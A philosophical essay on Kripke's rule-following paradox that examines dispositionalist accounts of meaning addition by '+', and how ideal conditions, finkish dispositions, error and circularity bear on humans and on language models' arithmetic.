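Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, looks for the mistake in the enlarged-brain proposal itself. He finds that "my dispositions in ideal conditions" can mean either the dispositions I *would have* if conditions were ideal, or the dispositions I *have now* to respond in certain ways if conditions were ideal. For example, someone may already be disposed to answer "5" to "68 + 57" if asked while on LSD, which is different from a disposition that the drug would give him.

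On the first reading, what a person means by "+" today depends on dispositions that only an imaginary counterpart of her has. Guardo finds this "quite puzzling" and sets it aside. The dispositionalist must intend the second reading, on which the disposition belongs to the person as she is.

Guardo then asks what it takes to have a disposition. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis revised the old analysis to handle finks. Roughly, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it now has some internal property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. The sorcerer's glass passes this test because its present structure would make it break when struck if the sorcerer left that structure alone. Guardo takes from Lewis only the requirement that a disposition depends on a property the thing actually has, not one it could acquire. A disposition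 that meets this requirement is an actuality-grounded disposition.

To be disposed to give the sum of two numbers too large for any human being to grasp, a person must have a property that would combine with the question to produce that sum. The enlarged-brain proposal suggests that this property is a certain state of a greatly enlarged brain. No human being has ever had such a brain, so none has ever had the disposition. If meaning addition required it, nobody would ever have meant addition, and Guardo takes this to refute the account.

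A dispositionalist could answer that the ordinary brain has the relevant property, and that the extra matter is just one of the ideal conditions, like the longer life. Guardo replies with the example of an old radio that is tuned to one wavelength and switched off. We would naturally say that it is not disposed to receive a different wavelength if switched on in ideal conditions. But if any missing property can count as one of the conditions, the ideal conditions can include being tuned to the other wavelength, and then the radio has the disposition after all. Switching the radio on changes its circumstances, whereas retuning it changes the property on which its reception depends.

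He also doubts that any state of an ordinary brain could survive the enlargement. Adding that much matter would drastically reorganise the brain, and is "not like connecting a new printer to your computer". He admits that this is speculative. This part of his argument is also the hardest to apply to machines, because engineers can give a computer more memory without disturbing the program it runs.

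### Adding one column at a time

Jared Warren gives the best reply to all this in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), because his reply doesn't require imagining a person with an enlarged brain. He starts with small sums, which a person can answer at once. For a longer sum, such as 1,091 + 2,906, she has no disposition to say "3,997" straight away, but she would get there through intermediate steps. For enormous numbers, she would die before finishing. Warren says she still has a composite disposition to give the sum, because she has each of the linked dispositions that would produce it if she carried them all out. Guardo, in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (2021), rejects Warren's theory on other grounds but finds this part of it promising.

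Guardo's example is 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825, as worked by someone so slow that he dies at around the fourteenth step. The steps begin on the right:

- 9 + 5 = 14, so he writes 4 and carries 1.
- 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so he writes 6 and carries nothing.
- 4 + 8 = 12, so he writes 2 and carries 1.
- 5 + 9 + 1 = 15, so he writes 5 and carries 1.

The fourteenth step is 1 + 3 = 4 and the fifteenth is 7 + 2 = 9. He will not live to complete them in this calculation, but he is disposed to add 1 and 3 and write down the result. Together, the fifteen steps give 945,366,953,405,264.

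Dispositions to add single columns offer an ingenious way around the finitude problem. Each of a column's two digits can take ten values, and there may or may not be a carry, so there are only 200 cases. Someone who can handle all 200 and move one place to the left has the dispositions that column addition requires for numbers of any length. These dispositions depend only on the person's current brain, so Guardo's 2012 argument does not apply to them.

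But a system can be disposed to get each step of a long sum right and still be disposed to get the whole sum wrong. Suppose it gets each column right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will then get all n columns right with probability 0.999ⁿ. That is about 37% for a sum with 1,000 digits, and about 0.0045%, or once in 22,000 attempts, for one with 10,000 digits.

Warren's definition selects the correct sum here only if we take what the system would nearly always do at each step and treat the exceptions as mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren admits that his answer to the finitude problem depends on solving the error problem.

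If a system's slips are scattered, we can pick out the correct sum without using the word "mistake" by choosing the most probable whole answer. The correct sum of two 10,000-digit numbers is very improbable, but any particular wrong answer is less probable by a factor of roughly a thousand or more. This method fails for Smith, who drops every carry, and for a model that always goes wrong on a certain arrangement of digits, because their most probable answer is itself wrong.

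### What joins the steps

Warren's definition also requires the dispositions to be linked. The slow adder would say "4" if asked for 1 + 3, but he has no disposition to go on from the fourteenth column to the fifteenth, because by then he will be dead. In the composite, the philosopher does this for him by passing along the carry and moving one column to the left. But the philosopher could also join the same 200 dispositions differently, for example by discarding the carry at every column after the millionth. Each step would still use a disposition that the adder has, and the resulting function would agree with addition on every sum he could finish.

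A dispositionalist can reply that this way of joining the steps doesn't match how the person adding works. At each column he looks at two digits and a carry, writes a digit, and moves left. Nothing in him counts the columns. If he were in the same state at the millionth column as at the second, with the same kind of marks in front of him, he would do the same thing, because the causes would be the same. A quadder would need an extra mechanism to register when the threshold has been passed. Whether a system has one is a physical fact that can be stated without mentioning meaning.

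This seems the most promising answer to what links the steps, though it too relies on an idealisation. It assumes that the adder would stay in the same state for a million columns, when in fact he would tire and eventually die. This is a more modest assumption than a brain the size of the universe, because it removes wear without adding new powers. It has the adder keep the property on which his disposition rests, as Lewis's analysis allows.

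The reply also depends on describing exactly how the system works, not just what it does most of the time. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, shows why with the example of a person who attempts a sum again and again. He asks what makes it true that she adds every time and does not "temporally quadd", which means to quadd on prime-numbered attempts and add on all the others. Only 78,498 of her first million attempts are prime-numbered, so even if she gives the sum every time, at least 92% of those answers fit temporal quaddition, and the proportion rises towards 100% as the attempts continue.

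Berg argues against Warren's requirement that a person's answers settle down over repeated attempts, but the same argument applies to columns. For the system that gets each column right 99.9% of the time, an account that may ignore exceptions at a rate of 0.1% must also allow a rule that discards the carry at every ten-thousandth column. That rule departs from column addition less often than the system does. Counting how often the steps fit a rule therefore cannot show which rule combines them.

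### Which changes leave the same model in place

None of these philosophers discusses language models here, but their distinctions apply directly to such models. A model's weights, network design and decoding rule together correspond to the present state of a person's brain. The question is which improvements only put this system in better circumstances, like switching on the radio, and which change the system itself, like retuning it.

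Extending the context window sometimes requires retuning the network and sometimes only removes an outside limit. Some networks learn a separate list of numbers for each position in the text, up to a fixed maximum. Extending their window means adding weights that the model does not have, which is retuning. Other networks, including the Llama and Qwen models, calculate positions with a formula that works at any distance. If the only obstacle is that the software rejects long inputs or the computer runs out of memory, engineers can remove it without changing any weights. Such a limit is outside the network, much as the packing around a glass is outside the glass's material.

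In this respect, the dispositionalist is better off with a model than with a human being. The model's current weights already determine what it would output for two numbers with two million digits each if its context window were extended and the weights left unchanged. This supplies the missing dispositions, but most of them would very probably be dispositions to give wrong answers, since models already fail on much shorter sums.

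Part of the reason is that a network does not see one column at a time. The component called attention collects information from all the tokens so far and gives each a share of the total. If the token that matters scores R above n − 1 others with equal scores, its share is

e^R / (e^R + n − 1)

With R at 10, its share is about 96% among 1,000 tokens but 2% among a million. So the model receives a different stimulus at the fifty-thousandth column than at the fifth, even if the digits and the carry are identical. The argument that the slow adder would treat every column alike, because he sees the same marks each time, therefore does not apply to a model that works through a sum in one long context.

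Higher numerical precision also leaves the weights unchanged. Computers store the network's intermediate results with a limited number of digits, so rounding can erase very small differences. More digits would let the network represent a share of 2%, or of a billionth, more exactly. They would not turn 2% back into 96%, because the formula, not rounding, causes the dilution. Higher precision is like clearer print for a human reader, and it can help only if the weights already make good use of the finer differences.

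An external scratchpad is the change that best suits Warren's proposal. Suppose a program stores the two long numbers in a file, shows the model one column and the carry, records the digit the model writes, and moves to the next column. The model's context stays short at every step, and it meets only the same 200 cases, which it handles well. The weights serve as the Turing machine's table and the file as its tape. With enough storage, this arrangement can add numbers of any length, apart from slips.

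The difficulty is that the program, not the model, now joins the steps. If the program discarded the carry after the millionth column, the same weights would help compute a quaddition-like function. A dispositionalist who wants the *model's* dispositions to fix what "+" refers to should therefore have the model choose each move, for example by writing "go one column left". The model should also not be given the column number, because its moves could then depend on that number. If the model still moves left in every case, the disposition that joins the steps is its own. This setup resembles a person with pencil and paper more closely than a bigger context window does.

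Replacing or retraining a model's weights produces a different system. Developers often extend a model's context window by training it further on long texts, which alters the property its old dispositions rested on. The AI agent that edited Qwen2.5-1.5B so that it could add 30-digit numbers also altered this property. Such results show that a model close to the original can be disposed to add long numbers, but not that the original was, just as retuning the radio doesn't show that it could receive the second wavelength before.

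### Theories of length generalisation

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang et al., 2025) gives a mathematical theory of what determines the behaviour of transformers, the networks behind most language models, on inputs longer than those in their training. The theory considers a series of transformers with ever longer context windows. For a window of n tokens, an idealised learner sees the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. Many networks will match all of these outputs, so the learner chooses one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly, according to a measure that penalises such things as extra layers, large weights and elaborate dependence on position.

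The "limit transformer" is a single idealised network that stands in for the whole series. It can read inputs of any length, but it can use position only through patterns that repeat at a fixed interval and through the distance between nearby tokens. Huang and colleagues prove that if such a network can compute a function, then from some window size onwards the learner's choice will be right for the entire window, including the half it was not trained on.

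Huang and colleagues conclude that no limit transformer of this kind can add numbers of every length. If two people each hold half of the input to such a transformer, they can work out its output by exchanging an amount of information that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. To add two n-digit numbers, they would have to exchange an amount proportional to n. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a transformer trained on short sums will add longer numbers correctly. This fits Barman and colleagues' observation that small models' performance collapsed on longer sums and improved when the digit positions were marked.

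Even where the theorem guarantees success, it helps a dispositionalist less than it may seem to, because each window size has its own network with its own weights. The theorem describes what larger networks would do after training on longer inputs. Those dispositions would belong to successors of today's model, which corresponds to the reading of "ideal conditions" that Guardo set aside.

In a later paper, *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zachary Izzo, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee (2025) prove bounds on how long the training inputs must be for some simple networks to extend correctly to longer ones. They show that a network extends correctly when its internal behaviour on longer inputs can be reproduced on shorter ones. This is consistent with Mohsenvand's proof that a network can pass any finite test and fail later, because Izzo and colleagues consider only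 a restricted class of networks.

A result about simpler machines shows how a learner's preference for the smallest machine can select the extension. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li, 2025) considers finite automata, which read an input one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states they are in. If the right automaton has n states, a learner that always picks the smallest automaton consistent with its data will find it after seeing all inputs of up to 2n − 2 symbols.

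An automaton that checks sums column by column from the right needs three states: no carry, a carry, and an error found. The correct verdicts on all sums of up to four columns are enough to single it out among automata with at most three states, and it is right about sums of any length. A checker for a quaddition that departs from addition after a million columns agrees with it on every sum of up to a million columns. The learner does not select this checker because it needs about a million states to count the columns.

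So the preference for the smallest machine, rather than the data, rules out quaddition. The preference for simple networks does the same in Huang and colleagues' theory. A limit on size alone would not rule it out for a real model, because counting to a million takes only 20 binary digits of memory and even a small language model has billions. If training favours simple solutions, that may help explain why a model extends its sums as it does, but it does not follow that its "+" refers to the simplest function that fits the data.

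## Setting mistakes aside with normal conditions

Even if a system's dispositions extend to every sum, however long, some will be dispositions to give wrong answers. Idealisation must therefore also distinguish a wrong answer from one that is correct under a different meaning.

According to Guardo, to solve the error problem the dispositionalist has to find a kind of disposition that yields the sum for every pair of numbers, and then revise the theory so that reference depends only on dispositions of that kind. In his privilege argument, he adds that the dispositionalist must also give a reason for favouring that kind. Warren has made the most detailed attempt at such a solution.

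### Warren's three conditions

Warren restricts the dispositions that fix reference in three ways:

- A disposition is general if the person gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of situations of a certain class.
- An answer is stable if rechecking tends to produce it again. In Berg's wording, the share of other answers approaches zero as the number of independent attempts increases.
- A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside the person interferes with her general cognitive functioning.

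On this account, a person means addition by "+" if, in normal situations, she has general and stable dispositions to answer with the sum. In Warren's example, Ludwig forgets to carry the 1 at the seventeenth step of a long sum. He has made a mistake in adding, rather than correctly computed some other function, because in normal situations he has a general and stable disposition to carry the 1 at that step.

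Normality excludes the answers people give when drunk, exhausted or distracted. Generality allows for the slips that even rested, sober people occasionally make. Stability helps with long calculations, where a single attempt shows little.

Warren defines interference by reference to the situations in which a person's cognitive mechanisms "were evolving and developing". He cannot define it as whatever makes people get sums wrong, because that would assume that "+" means addition. Human beings evolved in air that contains oxygen, so oxygen does not count as interfering with their thinking, even though it affects their answers. Warren borrows from philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, who explain what a mental state is about through the biological function of the mechanisms behind it, but he needs only their account of normal functioning. Berg doubts that even this account is free of hidden assumptions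 about meaning, but his argument does not depend on that doubt.

### Rechecking a long sum

Take again the system that gets each column right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. It almost never completes a 10,000-digit sum correctly, so it has no general disposition to give the right total. Now let it work each column three times and keep the majority result. With an error rate p of 0.001, the majority can be wrong only if at least two of the three attempts go wrong, which happens with probability

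3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

That is an error rate of 0.0003% per column, and the 10,000-digit sum now comes out right about 97% of the time. For a sum with a million digits, three attempts per column give the right total only about 5% of the time, but five attempts raise this to 99%. For a sum of any length, enough checks make the correct total as probable as one likes, and the number required grows slowly.

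This calculation shows that the stability condition needs careful wording. If errors are independent and equally likely on each attempt, the share of wrong answers approaches the error rate rather than zero. That rate is 0.1% for a single column and over 99.99% for the unchecked 10,000-digit total. The condition sets mistakes aside only if it concerns the answer on which repeated checks converge, rather than the proportion of individual attempts that produce it.

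Checking also doesn't correct systematic errors. Suppose that half of the system's errors recur whenever the same column comes up. Then checking can't reduce the error rate below 0.05% per column, and the system still gets a 10,000-digit sum right less than 1% of the time. Smith, who never carries, will answer "28" to "19 + 19" however often she checks it.

A language model under greedy decoding repeats its errors too. To get independent attempts, one has to sample or vary the question, for instance by reversing the two numbers. But if the two orders produce different answers, as they often did with Llama 3.1 8B, the disagreement shows that there is a mistake but not which answer is wrong.

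### Berg's counterexamples

Generality presupposes a class of situations, and Warren puts all questions of the form "x + y" in one class. Berg objects that the form of an expression does not determine which uses belong in the same class. Somebody may nearly always use "bank" for financial institutions and occasionally for the side of a river. If most of her uses fixed the reference, she could never talk about a river bank, so we have to divide her uses into two classes. But then the sceptic can do the same with "+". If she once answers "5" to "68 + 57", he can put that answer in a separate class and say that she was quadding correctly that time.

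Lane raises a related objection in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*. Dispositionalists assume that a speaker uses the same type of sign repeatedly, but they do not explain what makes two marks instances of one type. Lane thinks this assumes a solution to the rule-following problem in one place in order to solve it in another. The difficulty is practical for language models, whose training text contains "+" in sums, in Python programs that join pieces of text, and before the country codes of telephone numbers.

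Berg argues that even if an ambiguous word shows two steady patterns of use and mistakes show none, this does not settle which pattern a particular utterance belongs to. "The shop is next to the bank" could be a false statement about a financial institution or a true one about a riverbank.

That is right about the sentence taken alone, but the speaker has other dispositions at the time. Asked whether the shop might flood, she would answer differently depending on whether she had a river or a building in mind. Similarly, someone who had written "5" by mistake would cross it out on checking, whereas someone who was quadding would leave it. The sceptic can insist that the person who crosses it out was quadding and went back to addition before she checked. This requires a change of meaning without any difference in her dispositions, and a dispositionalist can deny that there are such changes.

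In another case, a speaker nearly always says that 2 + 2 is 4 but once says that it is 9. Some function yields 9 for 2 and 2, and Berg thinks a speaker should be able to refer to it on a single occasion. Warren's generality condition seems to rule this out. A speaker can do it by first announcing a new definition, but she would then say "9" if asked again, at least until she withdrew the definition, so her disposition is general across those situations. Warren's condition excludes a single deviant use without such an announcement, and it is much less obvious that anyone can refer to a new function that way.

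Berg uses his rule of quadding on prime-numbered attempts to challenge the stability condition. If the person answers "125" every time, she violates the rule only on the prime-numbered attempts. These make up 25% of the first 100 attempts, 16.8% of the first 1,000 and about 7.8% of the first million. Their share of the first N attempts is roughly 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, so it approaches zero, though it drops to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ attempts. Her answers therefore meet the stability condition, as stated, for temporal quaddition as well as for addition. Berg adds that generality has the same weakness, since the situations in a class can also be numbered.

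Warren's best reply is to stop counting answers over a series and to consider the probability of each answer on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the person starts each one in the same state, with no record of whether it is the seventh or the eighth, so "125" is the most probable answer every time. Temporal quaddition fails as early as the second attempt, where it requires "5", a very improbable answer. With a language model, the probability of each answer is a definite number. A researcher can also run a million copies from the same state at the same moment, so that there is no seventh attempt. The revision requires little change to Warren's account, but it does not help with Smith.

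### Errors that nothing interferes with

Berg's other cases do not depend on how Warren words his conditions. In one, someone sees cows in a field on a dark, foggy night and calls them "horses". Warren can say that this is a mistake because she would call them "cows" in normal conditions. Berg thinks that this turns normal conditions back into ideal ones. The objection seems hasty, because even in the fog she has the disposition to call cows "cows" in daylight. Daylight also occurs every day, unlike a brain the size of the universe, so anyone can check what she would say by showing her the cows in the morning.

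He has a better point about the kind of mistake she made. She believed that the animals were horses, and "horses" was the right word for what she believed. Her use of the word was correct and its application to those animals was not. The reverse is possible too, when someone who thinks that "cow" means horse happens to call a cow a "cow". (He adds that an account based on what people apply a word to has trouble with "unicorn", which applies to nothing.)

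The same distinction matters in arithmetic. A model that is asked for 68 + 57, misreads 68 as 63 and answers "120" has added correctly, but with the wrong numbers. GPT-5 may be making a similar mistake when it lines up two long numbers wrongly. An account that only compares questions with answers will group these mistakes with a failure to carry, although only the failure to carry involves how the system handles "+".

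The most serious cases are errors made in normal conditions. Berg takes one from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who said that he could not tell elms from beeches. A speaker might call both kinds of tree "elms", consistently and in good light, although she knows that they are different kinds and that "elm" names only one of them. Her disposition passes all three of Warren's tests, so the account implies that her "elm" refers to both elms and beeches. If she mixed up the two words without any pattern, the account would imply that neither word refers to anything.

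Smith is the arithmetical counterpart. She is rested, sober and undisturbed, and she answers "28" every time. So "28" counts as correct under Warren's conditions, just as it did on the simple account. The conditions rule out occasional slips by people who have learned to add, but not consistent errors by people who have learned addition badly.

Warren concedes that errors remain in normal situations, writing in a passage Berg quotes that "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net". Berg asks what makes these answers errors if the person's dispositions in normal situations are supposed to set the standard. Warren can explain scattered slips as departures from what the person does in the overwhelming majority of such situations, which is his standard. But Smith's wrong answer is the one she gives in the majority of them, so he would have to say that she makes no mistake.

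He might look instead at how Smith responds to correction. If she counted two groups of 19 marbles together, she would presumably reach 38 and cross out the "28". Berg considers a proposal of this kind, on which a disposition counts only if the person would keep to it after learning more. He objects that if her dispositions had already made "28" correct, it would be irrational for her to give it up.

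But that objection can also support a different kind of dispositionalism. Smith's readiness to give way is also a disposition she already has. It suggests that her way of working through columns does not fix the reference of her "+", and that the connection between adding and counting may matter more.

### Tying meaning to simple inferences

In *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, Båve thinks the debate went wrong when Kripke took meaning addition by "plus" to depend on giving sums. Nobody would say that meaning prime by "prime" consists in being disposed to tell whether any given number is prime. More plausibly, meaning something by a word requires a disposition to accept an obvious statement that could serve as its definition. Philosophers such as Warren, who answer Kripke by breaking addition into simple steps, still want the steps to lead to the sum of any two numbers. On Båve's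 view, a person can have the concept of addition without being disposed to give those sums at all.

He works out the details for "and", which is simpler. From "snow is white and grass is green" one may infer "snow is white", and from the two separate statements one may infer their combination. In the first version of his account, a person has the concept if she would draw these inferences immediately whenever she considered them for a suitable length of time and had no motivating reason against them. A motivating reason is any belief, good reason or bad, that leads her not to draw the inference.

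These two conditions replace the long list of circumstances that critics cite against dispositionalism. A logician who refuses an obvious inference because of an eccentric theory has a motivating reason, as does someone who refuses because she disbelieves the conclusion or thinks she is too drunk to trust herself. Someone too confused to consider the inference does not meet the first condition. People rarely get such a simple step wrong in the way they get long sums wrong.

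The remaining case is a brain that fails to respond, as when a nerve cell does not fire. Båve does not add the condition that the brain is not malfunctioning, because functioning properly in this case would mean drawing the right inferences. The account would then reduce to the trivial claim that a person who has the concept draws the right inferences unless she fails to draw them. He instead requires that the conditional claims about her be true sufficiently often over a long enough period. This requirement is vague, but he argues that the line between having a concept and lacking it is also vague.

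Warren's generality condition also allows exceptions, but Båve points out that this is not enough to save an account based on whole sums. People who get most of their sums wrong may still have the concept of addition, and no reasonable threshold for "often" would include them. For simple inferences, the threshold can be high because they are so easy to make.

He only suggests a possible basic inference for "+", in which a person infers "there are m + n things that are F or G" from "there are m Fs and n Gs" and "no F is a G". This gives the right result for Smith. If she is told that a box holds 19 red marbles and 19 blue ones, she will readily agree that it holds 19 + 19 marbles, and can do so before calculating anything. Her answer of "28" is then a mistake about how many marbles 19 + 19 is.

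The inference also seems to exclude quaddition. If a box holds 68 red marbles and 57 blue ones, it holds 125 marbles. If "+" meant quus, the conclusion "there are 68 + 57 marbles" would be false, because 68 quus 57 is 5. To use this argument, the dispositionalist has to add that a symbol refers to whatever makes the basic inferences lead from truths to truths. He also has to take the number words and "there are" for granted, and the sceptic will question those next, as he did with "count". For numerals too long to take in, Båve relies on what the person would infer if she *could* consider them, which raises the problem of the enlarged brain again.

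The proposal applies well to language models. A model that cannot add two 50-digit numbers may still write the correct expression for the number of marbles in two boxes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a Python program instead of adding the numbers itself, it used "+" to set up the problem and left the calculation to the interpreter. Dispositions to use "+" in this way are probably much more reliable than dispositions to produce long totals. A dispositionalist would still have to say what counts, in a model, as considering an inference or having a reason against it.

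### Competence and performance in models

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, psychologists and linguists have set mistakes aside by distinguishing competence, which is roughly what somebody knows how to do, from performance, which is what she does on a particular occasion. A nervous student may fail a test on material she knows, and a student who doesn't know it may pass by cheating.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply this distinction to language models in only one direction. They readily suspect that a model with a good score lacks competence, but seldom that a model with a bad score has it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of the same double standard, in which people demand nearly perfect accuracy from models but overlook comparable errors in humans.

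To avoid attributing knowledge to models, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of factor that can make performance diverge from competence.

A model may fail a task because the task demands a skill besides the one being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Asking requires a model to judge sentences, which is a separate skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that cannot answer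 in the format a test requires but still assign a higher probability to the right completion.

Yan and colleagues' test, which replaced digits with arbitrary symbols, may be open to this objection. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a similar dispute about letter puzzles, on which models did worse after researchers scrambled the alphabet. Defenders of the models replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do poorly, and so did not isolate the skill being tested.

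A model may also have too little computation available. Many models can solve some problems only when they write out their working. One experimental model refines its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. With the same weights, it answers the same question wrongly after a few rounds and correctly after more.

The third factor is interference between mechanisms inside the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2. The networks first memorised answers and then developed a circuit that worked for all inputs. Even after the circuit had formed, the memorised answers kept reducing accuracy on new problems until further training removed them. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that a fully trained network can contain several such circuits at once, which may interfere with each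 other.

This looks like the kind of case Warren needs, in which researchers can find the interfering factor and watch it disappear. Millière and Rathkopf suggest testing for such factors by asking whether a failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts that contribute nothing when it succeeds.

The problem is that the test depends on what counts as success. Imagine a network with a circuit for addition and a second component that overrides it with "5" whenever a number has more than a million digits. The second component interferes if success means giving the sum, but it is an essential part of the mechanism if success means giving the quum. The definition of competence has the same problem, because someone must supply a standard before anyone can ask whether the system has the capacity to meet it. Researchers studying arithmetic supply addition,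 which is reasonable for their purpose, but a dispositionalist cannot use their result to explain why addition is the standard.

Recent technical definitions of a model's capabilities resemble Warren's conditions and have the same limitation. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even after small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the model's probability of solving a problem, with a threshold that separates reliable success from lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for steady patterns across groups of similar test items and treats a single failure as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". These criteria are all close to generality or stability, but each needs a score, and a sum is scored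 by comparing the answer with the true total.

A method in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) could at least help to locate a mistake. It measures how well a model does a task unaided, then with correct results for the earlier steps, then with false ones. In a long sum, a researcher could give the model the correct carry at each column. If its errors disappeared, they would have come from keeping track of carries, not from adding digits.

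A correct answer can be accidental. If a prompt instructs a model to reply "125" to everything, the model will get 68 + 57 right without adding. Many philosophers hold, roughly, that a person is able to do something if she would succeed if she tried, and some have adapted this idea to language models. They replace trying with the condition that doing the task is the best explanation of the model's output. Changing the input can test whether this condition holds. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 68 becomes 69 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". The model that always replies "125" fails the first half of this test. On this analysis, a model has an ability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever doing the task is the best explanation of its output.

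Even a perfect test of this kind would not show that capabilities fix reference, because a capable model can add, multiply and, if the prompt contains Kripke's definition, quadd. What its "+" refers to depends on which of these abilities the model uses when it processes the symbol under normal conditions, so the dispositionalist still needs an account of those conditions.

### What would count as interference in a model

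Warren's historical criterion extends naturally to language models. Normal conditions would be those in which training shaped the network, and interference would be anything from outside those conditions that disturbs the network's operation. None of these philosophers applies the criterion to the things that most often alter a model's arithmetic, and applying it to them gives mixed results.

Sampling noise seems the easiest to dismiss, because in the first stage of training a model predicts the next token of existing text and does not sample answers. But models that later learn by trial and error do sample, so noise is a normal condition for them. Warren can allow this, because the generality and stability requirements exclude scattered errors whatever their cause.

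On the historical criterion, a model's tokeniser is as normal for it as eyes are for a human being, because the model has usually used the same tokeniser throughout its training and the tokeniser plays a part in every correct answer. This makes it hard to class awkward tokenisation as interference, even though it resembles bad print. Handfield and Bird's objection about permanent internal obstacles applies equally here.

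So the dispositionalist has to rely on generality, which depends on the choice of class. Suppose a model had GPT-5's unevenness in an extreme form and nearly always gave the sum when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, but nearly always erred at other lengths. Two thirds of all lengths would then count against the claim that the model's "+" refers to addition. If each length forms its own class, the model's "+" would refer to addition at some lengths and to something else at the rest. Berg's question about which situations belong together would then arise from the model's own errors, without a sceptic having to invent a case.

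Prompts are harder still, because they can cause mistakes or change what a symbol means. Suppose we ask a model in one prompt to answer as a pupil who always forgets to carry, and in another tell it that "+" will stand for addition without carrying. Asked for 19 + 19, it may answer "28" both times, imitating a mistake in the first case and answering correctly in the second. Its dispositions to answer sums are the same under both prompts, so the difference must show up elsewhere, for example in what it would reply if asked whether the pupil got the sum right. This favours accounts like Båve's, which are based on more of a system's use of "+" than the totals it produces.

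Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. If a model trained at high precision makes more errors after this rounding, the rounding is interference under the historical criterion. But some developers train a model with the rounding already in place. The coarse weights are then normal for that model, even if another model acquired identical weights through damage. Two systems that would give the same answers could therefore differ in what their "+" refers to, which is hard to reconcile with the view that dispositions alone determine reference.

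The criterion does not clearly settle cases of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Suppose a developer takes a model that adds well and trains it on examples in which every sum involving a number above 10,000 is 5, until it reliably answers "5" to such questions. One can describe the result as a faulty adder or as a system that has learned a new function. The history of the weights does not decide between these descriptions, because the later examples shaped the network in the same way as the earlier ones. Calling one stage development and the other interference requires saying what the training was supposed to teach.

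## Where ideal conditions make the account circular

Stating what a model's training was supposed to teach comes very close to stating what its "+" refers to. A dispositionalist's explanation of reference is therefore circular if it relies on normal conditions and describes those conditions in terms of what training was supposed to teach. Accounts that use ideal conditions risk the same circularity, because a reductive account fails if its description of the conditions relies, even implicitly, on a notion it set out to explain.

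A speaker has many dispositions involving a word, and only some of them are dispositions to use it correctly. Boghossian argued in 1989 that a dispositionalist must therefore identify a property M that all the correct dispositions have and the incorrect ones lack, and must describe M without mentioning meanings or beliefs. The dispositionalist must also show why a disposition with M amounts to a standard that speakers would be moved to meet, but Boghossian argued that the theories then on offer already failed the first requirement. One proposal defines M in terms of ideal conditions. Critics have argued that this proposal is circular in at least six places, and some of their arguments are much better than others.

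### Using the right answers to define the conditions

The account is most plainly circular when it defines ideal conditions as those in which the speaker answers correctly. Guardo points out that if that is all anyone can say about them, the account uses the notion of a right answer to explain what a right answer is.

Lane shows how a dispositionalist's account might become circular. He imagines Gertrude, who often answers a sum correctly but sometimes gives a number one too high, sometimes rolls her eyes because she dislikes arithmetic, and sneezes whenever she hears "57". If all these responses count, her "+" does not refer to addition. The dispositionalist may reply that she gives the sum when other things are equal, but must then say what those other things are. Her lapses seem to have nothing in common except that she fails to give the sum.

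Kripke thought every attempt to describe the ideal conditions would be circular, but Guardo notes that Kripke never proves this and only predicts that "a little experimentation" will show the effort to be futile. One can list sleep, sobriety and a quiet room as conditions without mentioning sums. The circularity objection defeats any account that defines the conditions by the right answers, but it leaves open whether another definition would work.

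### The intention behind the enlarged mind

Kripke also finds the account circular when the conditions are described without mentioning right answers. The person whose brain has enough extra matter to grasp enormous numbers will give their sum if she means addition by "+", and their quum if she means quaddition. In a passage that Berg quotes, Kripke accepts that the claim about what she would answer is "true enough", but says that it presupposes an intention to mean one function rather than another. The sceptic has asked what such an intention consists in, so the dispositionalist cannot use it to answer him.

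Berg thinks the problem remains even if we stop talking about intentions. Suppose correct use of "+" depended on agreement within a community, and the community agreed on addition. We could then say that someone who means what her neighbours mean would give the sum in ideal conditions, but the community would be supplying the standard of correctness. According to Berg, a dispositionalist who is confident that the idealised speaker would give the sum also relies on some such standard, but never says where it comes from.

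The dispositionalist can reply that a claim about what would happen may be true for purely physical reasons. A stone dropped from 20 metres would land after about two seconds, whatever anyone intends. Similarly, the state of a speaker's brain and the laws of nature may determine what she would answer in other conditions. This is clearly true of a language model, because its output can be calculated from the weights, the input and the decoding rule, even by someone who had never heard of addition.

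This reply works only if the ideal conditions, described without reference to what the person meant by "+", determine whether she would add or quadd. "Extra brain matter" does not determine this, because a surgeon could connect it so that she added or so that she quadded. If we require the surgeon to preserve what she meant by "+", the account relies on the meaning it is supposed to explain.

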